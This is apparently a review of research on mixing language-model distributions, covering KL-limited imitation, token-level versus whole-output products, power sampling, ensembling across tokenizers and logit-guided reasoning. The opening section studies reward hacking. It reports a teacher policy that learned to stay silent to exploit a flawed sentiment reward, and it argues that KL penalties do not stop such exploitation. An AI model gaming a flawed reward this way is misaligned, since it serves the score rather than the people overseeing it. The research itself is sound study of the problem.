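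The imitator must keep some weight on hypotheses such as "people behave normally until event E, then do something else", because no evidence can rule them out before E happens. Cohen and colleagues prove that after a simple, unprecedented event, some policy gets close to the maximum reward while diverging little from the imitator. The upper bound on this divergence depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the reward. More training data raises the bound extremely slowly, because there is nearly always some simple event that hasn't happened yet. If the reward is flawed, the policy that maximises it may be one the trusted people would never follow. The proof uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that no computer can carry out.

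In a practical test, they trained a policy on top of the Mixtral-8x7B base model to play a teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. They limited the total divergence over a 256-token episode to 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing and an empty student reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few responses, and continuing the silence added very little. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, rated the base model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and 85% with the 10-nat policy. In longer episodes with the same total limit, silence was at least as frequent, even though the average divergence per token was lower.

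The experiment supports the claim that a policy can incur a penalty once for switching to a simple behaviour and then continue it with little further penalty. It used one model and one crude reward, and Cohen and colleagues say it doesn't confirm another step in their argument, that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they are optimal.

A KL limit can be weak even with a perfect reference. By Vijayavallabh's formula, a limit of 10 nats allows an event that happens once in a million texts under the reference to happen 76% of the time. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a KL penalty controls how much a policy changes but not in which direction. The penalty guarantees that exploiting a flawed reward stays rare only if such exploitation is rare under the reference and the divergence is small. Measuring closeness by the states a policy visits may not solve the problem.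 *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tried this in small gridworlds and often found no penalty strength that ranked the desired policy above both the exploiting policy and the cautious starting policy.

One commenter on a LessWrong post about the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues doubted that imitation is fundamentally more limited than reward. They argued that a system that can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Another replied that reward extends further, since we might reward a cure for malaria even if we would not have taken the steps that led to it. A commenter also compared the result to adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to fool a classifier, and suggested testing whether text looks normal in summary as well as token by token.

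Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. If the trusted policy is among those hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does. This is the unnormalised minimum again, with a request for help in place of abstention, and its factor of 1 doesn't grow with length. An earlier proof shows that the requests become rare over time, but nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but where catastrophic outcomes are possible, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

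## Experiments that compare token-level and whole-output mixtures

Chan and colleagues ran a small test that shows the difference between token-level and whole-output products in readable text. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that suit both, which should be the names of physicists who also write books.

### Carl Sagan and "a great guy"

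They found 200 completions with a beam search, which extends the highest-scoring partial texts in parallel, and used the token-level product as the score. They then scored each completion under both the token-level and the whole-output product, normalising the latter over the 200 completions.

Relative to the whole-output score, the token-level product gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." To check this, the researchers scored the same completions under a third prompt that states the joint condition directly: "My favorite physicist and author is". The probabilities under this prompt had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-output scores and 0.090 with the token-level scores, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero.

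This can happen even if the two prompts agree completely. Suppose, as an invented example, that both prompts give the first word "a" a probability of 10%, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, and give "Carl" a probability of 2%, always followed by "Sagan". Each complete phrase beginning with "a" then has a probability of 1%, and "Carl Sagan" has 2%. Multiplying the two prompts' probabilities for whole phrases gives 0.0001 and 0.0004, so the whole-output product makes "Carl Sagan" four times as likely as any one of the other phrases. The token-level product first multiplies the probabilities of the first words alone, which gives 0.01 for "a" and 0.0004 for "Carl", a ratio of 25 to 1. After renormalising, each of the ten endings again has a probability of 10%, so each phrase beginning with "a" is 2.5 times as likely as "Carl Sagan".

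The test multiplies probabilities without taking a root, so the weights are each 1 instead of summing to 1. The overlap factor is therefore small where the prompts make different endings likely, and also where each prompt leaves many endings possible. Both effects probably apply to openings like "a".

The correlation of 0.090 probably exaggerates the token-level mixture's failure, because the search kept only completions with high token-level scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers any correlation. The correlation of 0.958 is partly expected, since GPT-2 supplies every score and a name with high probability after each prompt separately will usually have high probability after the joint prompt too. Still, the example clearly shows that the whole-output product is the right choice for someone who wants physicist-authors.

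### Sequential Monte Carlo, step by step

To sample from that product without scoring every possible text, Chan and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo. For a product, it works as follows:

1. Start $M$ empty texts, called particles, each with a weight of 1.
2. Extend every unfinished text by one token drawn from the token-level product.
3. Multiply that text's weight by the normaliser $Z(s)$ from the same step, which is low where the members disagree.
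4. Compute the effective number of texts, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. This equals $M$ if all the weights are the same and 1 if a single text has all the weight.
5. If the effective number is below a threshold (90% of $M$ in the main experiments), draw $M$ texts from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and give them all the same weight.
6. Once every text is complete, pick one in proportion to its weight.

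In the earlier example, two members disagree for ten tokens after x and agree after y. If five of ten texts begin with x and five with y, each x text has a weight of 0.6 after one token of disagreement. The effective number is then 9.4, so the sampler keeps the same texts. After the second token, the weight is 0.36 and the effective number is 8.2, which is below nine, so the sampler draws ten new texts. Each has a 26% chance of beginning with x. The sampler repeats this as the disagreement continues, until few or no x texts remain.

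The same procedure works for the other generalised means if the sampler merges the members' probabilities for the whole text so far. For an average, the sampler uses the exact next-token formula with updated member weights, so the weights in step 3 never change and a single text is already an exact sample.

For a product, the result's quality depends on $M$, because the sampler can't recover a text it dropped early. If the sampler weights finished texts without redrawing, the number of texts it needs grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the whole-output and token-level distributions. It needs about 20 texts for a divergence of 3 nats and about 20,000 for 10 nats.

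Mixing is also slower than running a single model. On one of the benchmark tasks, a single 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 0.33 seconds per example, token-level mixing took 1.93, and sequential Monte Carlo took 4.62 with 10 texts and 19.54 with 75. When the models being mixed have different vocabularies, the sampler has to work byte by byte, and with 10 texts it took between 76 and 155 seconds.

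### Results on structured tasks

The benchmarks have answers that a program can check: writing a JSON object that fits a given schema, sorting words alphabetically (from the BIG-Bench Hard collection), translating questions into SQL database queries (Spider), grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions (MMLU). Chan and colleagues used 100 examples of each. In most experiments, the two members were one model under two different prompts. The score is expected accuracy, meaning the chance that one text drawn from the mixture is correct. With 10 texts per example and five repetitions, the results in per cent were:

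| Task | Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | Llama 3.1 8B | 37.1 | 35.9 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 13.6 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 15.8 | 9.6 |
| | Phi-4 14B | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.0 | 28.5 | 27.3 |
| SQL | Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 36.9 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 39.3 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.5 | 50.2 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 52.4 |
| | Phi-4 14B | 36.4 | 30.9 | 35.8 | 35.7 | 33.6 |
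| JSON | Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3 | 86.1 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 86.9 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 95.9 | 94.3 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| | Phi-4 14B | 82.3 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 87.1 | 86.1 |
| Arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B | 72.1 | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 73.4 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 66.8 | 84.8 | 79.1 | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| | Phi-4 14B | 15.4 | 5.3 | 28.4 | 33.1 | 3.9 |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.5 | 58.3 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 71.9 | 73.3 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 71.9 |
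| | Phi-4 14B | 73.5 | 77.2 | 75.2 | 75.3 | 74.2 |

The minimum scored higher than the average in all 15 rows, and the product scored higher in 14 and tied in one. The minimum beat the better of the two prompts in only nine rows, mostly by 2 to 6 points, and no rule beat it on multiple choice. The largest gain was for Phi-4 on arithmetic, but its original scores were so low for a model of that size that the failures were probably formatting errors. Combining two different models under the same prompt also beat the better model on word sorting and SQL.

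The averages did poorly because, as noted earlier, a whole-output average can't beat its better member. The proof splits the average's total probability on correct texts into one sum per member:

$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \Phi(y) = \sum_k w_k \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} p_k(y) = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{acc}_k \le \max_k \mathrm{acc}_k$$

With equal weights, a whole-output mixture should score exactly halfway between its two members, so we can use its scores to check the measurements. Most of the averages in the table are within about two points of halfway, but Phi-4's average on arithmetic is 3.9% when it should be 10.4%. Llama's average on SQL is 39.3%, which is higher than the score for either prompt and so can't be an exact average. Differences of one or two points elsewhere in the table are therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

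A product avoids this limit when the members make different mistakes. Suppose a question has one right answer and two wrong ones, and each of two prompts gives the right answer a probability of 0.4. If the first prompt gives the wrong answers 0.5 and 0.1 and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.5, the average is right 40% of the time, the product 47% and the minimum 67%. If both prompts give 0.5 to the same wrong answer, all three rules are right 40% of the time. In the experiments, mixing helped mainly on examples where both prompts did moderately well.

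These results compare merging rules with each other, and there is less evidence on whether whole-output mixing beats token-level mixing under the same rule. For Phi-4 on word sorting, going from token-level mixing to ten weighted texts raised accuracy from 26.6% to 29.0% with the minimum and from 26.2% to 28.5% with the product, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Across the tasks for which Chan and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of texts, accuracy with minima and products tended to improve over the first few texts and levelled off by ten. But an earlier version of the paper, which used somewhat different prompts, found little difference between the best token-level rule and the best whole-output rule. The whole-output rule led by a point or less in some settings, while the token-level rule led by 1.4 points for Qwen on SQL (52.6% against 51.2%) and by 2.7 points for Llama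 on word sorting (45.0% against 42.3%).

Step 5 of the algorithm, which redraws the texts, seems to have contributed little. When the sampler skipped it and only weighted the texts at the end, accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points.

### A model multiplied by itself

If both members are the same model, a product whose weights sum to one is just that model. If the weights sum to some larger number $\alpha$, the product raises the model's probabilities to the power $\alpha$. Applied to each token, this is ordinary low-temperature sampling, at a temperature of $1/\alpha$. Applied to whole outputs, it gives what researchers call the power distribution:

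$$\pi_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{Z_\alpha}$$

This special case is useful because there is no disagreement between members, so any difference between the two samplers comes from where the normalising happens.

Consider a model that writes two tokens. It begins with $a$ 60% of the time and then writes $a$ or $b$ with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Otherwise it begins with $b$, and then either token is equally likely. Let the exponent $\alpha$ be 2. Low-temperature sampling squares the first-token probabilities and renormalizes, so it begins with $b$ with probability $0.16/0.52 = 0.308$. The power distribution instead squares the probabilities of the four complete texts (0.54, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.20) and renormalizes, which lowers the probability of beginning with $b$ to 0.213. This probability is lower because $b$ leads to two moderately likely texts, while $a$ leads to one very likely text.

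In an example from *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), one opening leads to a single text with probability 0.40, and another leads to two texts with probability 0.25 each. Low temperature favors the second opening, while the power distribution favors the first. (The printed probabilities sum to 0.9, but the comparison depends only on their ratios.) Karan and Du argue that reasoning requires the power distribution's choice, because a few tokens often decide whether a solution succeeds, and a token can look good on average even when every path after it is weak.

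Their sampler uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which reaches a distribution by repeatedly revising a sample. It writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature, then proposes ten rewrites. For each one, it picks a random position in the text and rewrites everything from there to the end of the block. It accepts or rejects each rewrite by a rule that, given enough rewrites, produces exactly the power distribution. It then moves on to the next block. Like VGB, it can undo an early choice, but it does so without a value function.

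They tested it with $\alpha = 4$ on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The change in accuracy from low-temperature sampling to power sampling, in per cent, was:

| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 69.0 → 74.8 | 51.2 → 57.3 | 35.3 → 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8 → 70.6 | 52.4 → 62.2 | 30.3 → 31.8 |
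| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 47.8 → 50.8 | 58.5 → 73.2 | 29.3 → 36.4 |

Every cell improved by 1.5 to 14.7 points. On MATH500, power sampling came within four points of versions of the Qwen models that had been trained with reinforcement learning on similar problems, and on HumanEval it beat them. It used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. However, low temperature alone provided much of the total gain with fewer tokens. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 49.6% on MATH500 at normal temperature, and lowering the temperature accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained over that score.

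Two groups proposed faster samplers in 2026. Ji and colleagues estimate the missing factor for each candidate by generating several short continuations with the model. Azizi and colleagues' method, Power-SMC, uses sequential Monte Carlo, which suits graphics processors because it extends all the texts at the same time.

### Whether the samplers reach their target

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) make the most direct challenge in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*. They argue that at realistic budgets, none of the three methods samples from the power distribution, and that all three instead keep the most likely candidates and discard the rest.

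These methods have trouble because the log-probabilities of long blocks of text differ by tens of nats. If a rewrite is 10 nats less likely than the text it would replace, its relative weight in the power distribution is about $10^{-7}$ at $\alpha = 1.5$ and $10^{-17}$ at $\alpha = 4$. In ten attempts, the sampler would almost certainly reject such a rewrite every time at either setting, unless the correction for how it proposes rewrites made up the difference. Talwar and colleagues found that this correction hardly matters at high $\alpha$. Over 400 steps, the Markov chain behaved much like hill climbing on likelihood and tended to get stuck. In Ji and colleagues' method, the estimated factor is an average of terms that vary by hundreds of nats, so the single most likely continuation determines it.

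Unequal weights are a problem for Power-SMC. With 64 texts and $\alpha = 4$, the effective number of texts fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of each redraw. By the end, the 64 texts shared only six distinct beginnings. On one MATH500 problem, the likelihood of the sampled texts was nearly the same at $\alpha = 1.5$, 2 and 4, although the true power distribution puts more weight on likely texts as $\alpha$ rises.

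If likelihood-guided search is what produces the gains, a plain search should produce them too. Talwar and colleagues wrote 16 texts in parallel at low temperature and, after every 64 tokens, kept the four most likely and copied them. They also tried an ordinary best-of-N, which writes several complete texts and returns the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Finally, they trained a model to match the power distribution, a method they call Power-RLOO. In the formula for reward-guided targets given earlier, a reward of $\beta(\alpha-1)\log p(y)$ turns the target $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ into $p(y)^\alpha$, so standard reinforcement learning can aim for it. The training starts from low-temperature sampling, which leaves only the look-ahead correction to learn. Accuracies in per cent, with MATH500 first and GPQA second, were:

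| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal temperature | 39.0 / 28.6 | 73.1 / 35.9 | 38.9 / 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Best-of-N | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
| Search with copying | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO | collapsed | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

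On MATH500, the search with copying achieves 80% to 100% of Power-SMC's improvement over low-temperature sampling. On GPQA, low-temperature sampling does almost as well as Power-SMC and better than the search with copying.

The trained model's results are mixed. With the instruct version of Qwen, it had the highest accuracy of any method on both benchmarks, although its 4.5-point lead over best-of-N on GPQA amounts to about nine of 198 questions. With Phi, it did worse than Power-SMC on mathematics. With the base version of Qwen, it collapsed into very short answers because the whole-output product gives more weight to outputs that stop early. On this account, the samplers avoid the collapse because they never get close to the distribution that would cause it. Karan and Du's results fit this explanation, since their average answer on MATH500 grew from 600 to 679 tokens.

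The criticism has limits. The accuracy table omits Karan and Du's original sampler, whose gains on GPQA were larger than Power-SMC's. It also omits programming, where the original study found its largest gains. Talwar and colleagues can measure the trained model's distance from the power distribution only up to an unknown constant, so they know that training brought the model closer but not how close. Their best single result, with the instruct model, came from the method that most faithfully targets the power distribution. The study does establish that a gain from "power sampling" is no evidence that the power distribution produced it.

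### When correct texts become likelier and votes get worse

Many systems use self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several sampled answers. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, replaced the ordinary samples with power samples at $\alpha = 4$. Accuracy fell in seven of the nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, by as much as 18.5 points.

A vote combines all the texts that reach the same answer, whereas the power distribution favors individual texts that are already likely. Suppose a model can reach the right answer by three derivations, each with a probability of 12%, and one particular wrong answer by a single derivation with a probability of 17%. The remaining 47% is spread over 47 different mistakes. The right answer has a total probability of 36%, so a vote over many samples will select it. Raising every probability to the fourth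 power and renormalizing nearly eliminates the scattered mistakes, but it also increases the 17% derivation's advantage over each of the 12% ones. The right answer now has a probability of 43% and the wrong one 57%. A single sample is therefore right more often than before, but a vote over many samples will select the wrong answer.

This explains how power sampling can raise accuracy in the single-answer tests and lower it here. It also qualifies Karan and Du's claim that their sampler keeps its variety. They base that claim on the chance that at least one of many samples is correct, which stays as high as the base model's. That chance also rises in the invented example, because it depends only on the total probability of correct texts.

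Yang and colleagues identify a second problem, which is that the same exponent changes some distributions far more than others. For $\alpha$ close to 1, the KL divergence from the original model is about $(\alpha-1)^2/2$ times the variance of the log-probability across texts. At $\alpha = 1.1$, the divergence is about 0.02 nats for a question whose log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 2 nats, and 0.5 nats for one with a standard deviation of 10. To correct this, they weight each text's vote by its likelihood rank among the samples for the same question, with the extra weight levelling off towards the top ranks. They report that this reverses the losses and beats an ordinary vote with the same number of samples.

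The same objection applies to whole-output products of different models. These products multiply the probabilities of exact texts before anyone groups the texts by answer, so an answer that the models reach through many different texts can end up less probable than one that both reach through a single text.

### Does sampling closer to the target help?

Chan and colleagues give the main evidence that outputs tend to be more accurate when the sampler is closer to the whole-output mixture. Sequential Monte Carlo estimates the normaliser $Z$, and a higher average log-estimate means that the sampler is closer to that mixture. They correlated the average log-estimate with accuracy on each example as the number of texts varied. For products, the average correlation in an earlier version of the paper ranged from 0.03 to 0.31 across nine combinations of model and task, and most of these correlations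 were statistically significant. For averages, the correlation was close to zero, as the theorem on averages predicts.

These correlations are weak, and they don't distinguish between two explanations. Adding texts brings the sampler closer to the whole-output product, but it also gives the sampler more candidates from which to pick one that is likely under both prompts. The redrawing result makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. If the sampler does as well without ever copying or dropping a text, it is writing ten texts with the token-level product and weighting them at the end, which is a soft version of best-of-ten. The obvious control would be to write ten texts this way and return the one with the highest joint probability, but Chan and colleagues treat such selection as a separate question and don't include it as a baseline.

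The two sets of experiments also differ in output length. A line of JSON, a sorted list or an SQL query is short, and 10 to 25 texts were enough for the estimate of $Z$ to level off. Answers in the experiments of Talwar and colleagues could run to about 1,500 tokens, and 64 texts were too few. Two prompts that lead to different mistakes also provide information that one model raised to a power does not, so agreement between them may be a better guide to correctness than a single model's confidence. The evidence is therefore strongest for a whole-output product of two members on short, checkable answers. For long reasoning, these samplers don't reach the whole-output distribution, and the one attempt to train a model towards it helped one model, did little for another and made a third stop almost as soon as it had started.

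## Experiments on long reasoning, mathematics and code

The clearest failure of token-level mixing on long answers is in *When to Ensemble*. The paper tests UniTE, a method that averages the members' probabilities at every step and writes the token with the highest average. In the main test, the members are Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM3-8B, two instruction-tuned models of similar ability from different developers. The last column adds a remedy called SAFE. Accuracies in per cent were:

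| Test | Qwen2.5 | InternLM3 | UniTE | UniTE with SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-redux), direct answer | 68.9 | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| General knowledge, reasoning written out | 74.9 | 76.9 | 73.4 | 77.9 |
| Science (ARC-Challenge), direct answer | 87.4 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Science, reasoning written out | 88.7 | 90.3 | 88.0 | 90.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500), reasoning written out | 72.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 77.6 |

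Averaging does no harm when the models answer a multiple-choice question directly. When they write out their reasoning first, the mixture scores below both models on all three benchmarks, and on MATH500 it scores 13 points below the weaker one. Qwen2.5-7B and a third model, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, each score 72.4% on MATH500, but their mixture scores 43.4%.

### When tokenizers split a word differently

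Most of this loss comes from differences in how the models divide text into tokens. Suppose one model's tokenizer treats "Sofia" as a single token and the other's builds it from pieces that begin with "So". If the mixture outputs "So", the first model has to continue from a prefix that it would almost never have seen in training, and its next-token probabilities become unreliable. In the paper's example, a test problem about a girl called Sofia, the mixture first wrote "SofÃa" and continued correctly for a few steps. The next time the name came up, it wrote "Sof" and then "Ã" over and over.

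Such mismatches are common, because any two of these three models split only 40% to 60% of 5,000 everyday English words the same way. A direct answer is a single letter, so it avoids the problem.

SAFE mixes only where the tokenizers agree and where mixing could change the text:

1. The strongest member writes five tokens on its own.
2. The other members check these tokens in a single pass. They look for the first token where the text so far ends at a token boundary for every member, and where the average might prefer a different token.
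3. At that position, the method averages the members' probabilities and writes the token with the highest average. The strongest member then continues from there.

If no token's average probability reaches 0.5, SAFE also sharpens the distribution, for instance by adding the probabilities of longer tokens to that of a shorter token they begin with.

With SAFE, UniTE mixed only 3.8% of the tokens on MATH500 and scored 77.6% (77.4% in a second table). The second model could still influence the other 96%. SAFE skips mixing for a token when all the other members also rank it first or when its average probability exceeds one half, and the paper proves that the average would have chosen the same token in both cases. Skipping these tokens therefore saves time without changing the text. Apart from sharpening, only the rule against mixing where the tokenizers disagree changes the text. UniTE with SAFE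 but without sharpening already scores 76.6%, so that rule accounts for nearly all of the recovery from 59.6%.

The finding that mixing under 1% of tokens can be enough comes from a different base method, GaC, which mixes only when the main model gives its top token a probability below 0.5. With SAFE added, GaC mixed 0.71% of tokens on MATH500 and scored 76.0%, against 74.8% for the better member. The difference is six problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. On the general-knowledge and general-reasoning benchmarks, the same combination mixed about 4% to 6% of tokens.

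### Were the plans in conflict?

The drop to 59.6% is therefore weak evidence that two models interfere with each other when they share a solution. Once the tokenizer problem is fixed, they can write one solution together without losing accuracy, which suggests that each can usually follow a plan the other has begun. But this is a mild test. UniTE always picks the most probable token, so the text never switches between members at random, as it does when tokens are sampled from the averaged distribution. The members also agree on most tokens, the answers are usually a few hundred tokens long, and neither member is a reasoning model trained to explore and backtrack.

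The paper's results suggest that some conflict remains. Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B split more than 99% of the English words in the word list identically. Averaging the two models at every token raised the MATH500 score from the better model's 49.8% to 54.0%, but lowered the score on GSM8K's arithmetic problems from 85.9% to 80.0%. SAFE raised the GSM8K score only to 84.1%. The word list contains no numerals, so differences in how the tokenizers split numbers may explain part of the loss.

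The paper also gives a worked example. Terry eats two yogurts a day, and a pack of four costs \$5. How much does he spend in 30 days? Qwen2.5 multiplies 15 packs by \$5, and EXAONE multiplies 60 yogurts by \$1.25, the price of one yogurt. Both get \$75. The UniTE mixture of the two calculates that Terry eats half a pack a day, multiplies this by \$1.25, and gets \$18.75 for the 30 days. Each step comes from a sound method, but the mixture has multiplied a number of packs by the price of a single yogurt. A single model can also confuse its units, and the paper doesn't report how often this kind of error occurs, so the example shows only what a conflict between plans could look like.

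### A small reasoning model that guides a large one

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, report a much better result with a different kind of mixture. Their method, ThinkLogit, applies the proxy-tuning equation to long reasoning:

$$z_{\text{large}} + a\,(z_{\text{guide}} - z_{\text{base}})$$

The large model is Qwen2.5-32B, which has no training in long reasoning. The guide is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and the base is the same model before that training. The difference between the two small models raises the probability of tokens such as "Wait", which begin a check or a change of approach.

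In a second version, the researchers trained the guide further on 10,000 pairs of answers to mathematics problems. In some pairs, the preferred answer was a correct one from the large model and the other was a wrong one from the guide, and in the rest it was the reverse. This teaches the guide to correct the large model's mistakes without overriding its correct answers. The table gives average accuracy over eight attempts per problem, in per cent, with at most 8,192 tokens per attempt:

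| Benchmark | Guide alone | Large model alone | ThinkLogit | With trained guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 21.7 |
| AMC 2023 (competition mathematics) | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 58.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 52.4 |
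| Average | 33.1 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 43.5 |

The original guide raises the large model's average score by 21.5%, and the trained guide raises it by 24.2%. ThinkLogit beats both the guide and the large model on every benchmark, though on AIME 2025 it beats the guide by just one correct attempt out of 240. The trained guide helps most on mathematics, the subject of its extra training, and lowers the score on programming. A 32-billion-parameter model trained directly on DeepSeek-R1's solutions averages 60.2%, so guidance achieves about 30% of the gain from full training.

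Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter guide with a 7-billion-parameter one raised the AIME 2024 score from 22.5% to 35.8%. The comparison doesn't include the larger guide's own score, so it doesn't show whether the combination did better than that guide alone.

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues justify the formula by treating the ratio of guide to base as a reward and multiplying it into the large model's probabilities for complete responses. That justification applies to a whole-output mixture, but the method samples from a token-level mixture. The method works on these benchmarks, but the appendix doesn't explain why.

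### Half the guidance is worse than none

An earlier version of the paper gives the best evidence on how the mixture behaves between its extremes, because it reports accuracy and average answer length at several guidance strengths. By default, Zhang and colleagues left the first 100 tokens unguided, because guiding every token could make the text repetitive.

| Setting | AIME 2025 | Tokens | AMC 2023 | Tokens |
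|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 8.3% | 1,103 | 57.2% | 835 |
| Large model made to continue | 7.1% | 8,003 | 49.1% | 7,990 |
| Strength 0.5 | 5.8% | 4,282 | 36.6% | 2,399 |
| Strength 1 | 19.2% | 5,977 | 62.2% | 4,343 |
| Strength 1, guided from the first token | 17.9% | 6,795 | 50.9% | 6,442 |
| Strength 1.5 | 13.3% | 4,875 | 41.9% | 3,381 |

Half-strength guidance gives lower accuracy than either of the settings around it, and on AMC 2023 it scores 21 points below the unguided model. We might expect a compromise between short and long reasoning to score between those two settings. The half-strength mixture also writes nearly three times as much as the large model and gets far fewer answers right. Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to showing an incoherent hybrid, in which two workable styles combine into one that works worse than either.

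Inconsistent guidance, which proxy tuning produces even at strength 1, may have contributed to the drop, but the researchers didn't test this.

Guiding the first 100 tokens as well lowers accuracy on AMC 2023 by 11 points and makes the answers about 50% longer. In the second row, the decoder replaces the end-of-text token with "Wait" so that the model keeps writing. This produces the longest answers in the table but doesn't improve accuracy, so ThinkLogit's improvement can't come from length alone.

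### Does "Wait" mean that the model is reconsidering?

Zhang and colleagues counted keywords to find out whether the large model had learned to check its work. They treated words such as "mistake" and "actually" as signs of backtracking, "alternatively" and "suppose" as signs of trying another approach, and "check" and "verify" as signs of verification. The large model used these words very rarely on its own but often under guidance.

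A count of such words can rise without any change in the reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) studies the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that served as the guide. Inserting a single "wait" made further "wait" tokens about 100 times as likely over the next 20 positions, so one insertion can produce a series of them. Suppressing such tokens shortened answers to MATH500 problems by about 1,000 tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. *Oops, Wait* (2026) similarly finds that fine-tuning on a small set of examples can teach a model to use these words without the robustness that usually accompanies them.

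Accuracy and individual solutions are better evidence. On one polynomial problem, the guide answered 100 and the large model answered 55. The combination started to write a program, dropped that approach, found an error in its algebra and reached the correct answer of 15.

The failures follow a different pattern. One problem involved a game in which two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The mixture correctly worked out that a player facing 21 tokens can win, but then listed 21 as a losing position. This error hid the repeating pattern that solves the problem, so the mixture kept checking one stack size after another until it reached its length limit. In another problem, it derived "18 = 9" from a false assumption, then repeatedly reread the question instead of dropping the assumption. In a third, it set up the right equations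 but missed the idea needed to solve them, then repeated the same derivation for over 1,000 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues attribute these loops to guidance that pushes the model to continue when it has nothing useful to add, and they suggest weakening the guidance when the text starts to repeat. They don't report how often the guide fails in the same ways by itself, so the examples don't show that mixing caused the failures.

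### Choosing an expert for every token

Another group of methods picks one model at each step. In *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), each model proposes a token. For each proposal, the system estimates the reward the complete text would receive if the same model wrote the rest, then subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model. It keeps the proposal with the highest score.

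Choosing each token's model by estimating the reward it would earn if it wrote the rest of the text alone can fail, because no single model will write the rest. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute*, illustrate this with two experts that never choose the same token. Only expert 1's tokens earn a reward in the first third of the text, and only expert 2's do after that. Using expert 1 and then expert 2 would earn the full reward. But expert 1 alone would earn one third of it and expert 2 alone two thirds, so the rule uses expert 2 from the start and misses the reward for the first third.

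FusionRoute replaces the estimates with a trained router, which is itself a language model. At each token, the router selects an expert and produces its own logits, which the system adds to the expert's. The result is a product of the two models' distributions. In the first stage of training, the router learns which expert best predicts the next token of a good answer, using only positions where the experts disagree. The second stage trains the router's logits on pairs of better and worse answers, and changes them most where the chosen expert doesn't already favour the better answer.

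Xiong and colleagues support the added logits with a theorem about the limits of selection alone. Their example is a text of $T$ tokens, each of which can earn a reward of up to 1. Only one sequence of expert choices over the first half of the text leads to a prefix from which the experts can keep earning the full reward. After any other sequence, the experts' tokens soon earn nothing. An ideal policy can write tokens the experts don't offer, so it can always earn the full reward from then on. Its value function is therefore equally high on every branch and can't be used to identify the right sequence of experts.

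With two experts and 40 tokens, a router that relies on these values has to guess 20 times, and it finds the right sequence about once in a million attempts. Otherwise it earns about 21 out of 40, even though some sequence of expert choices would earn almost 40.

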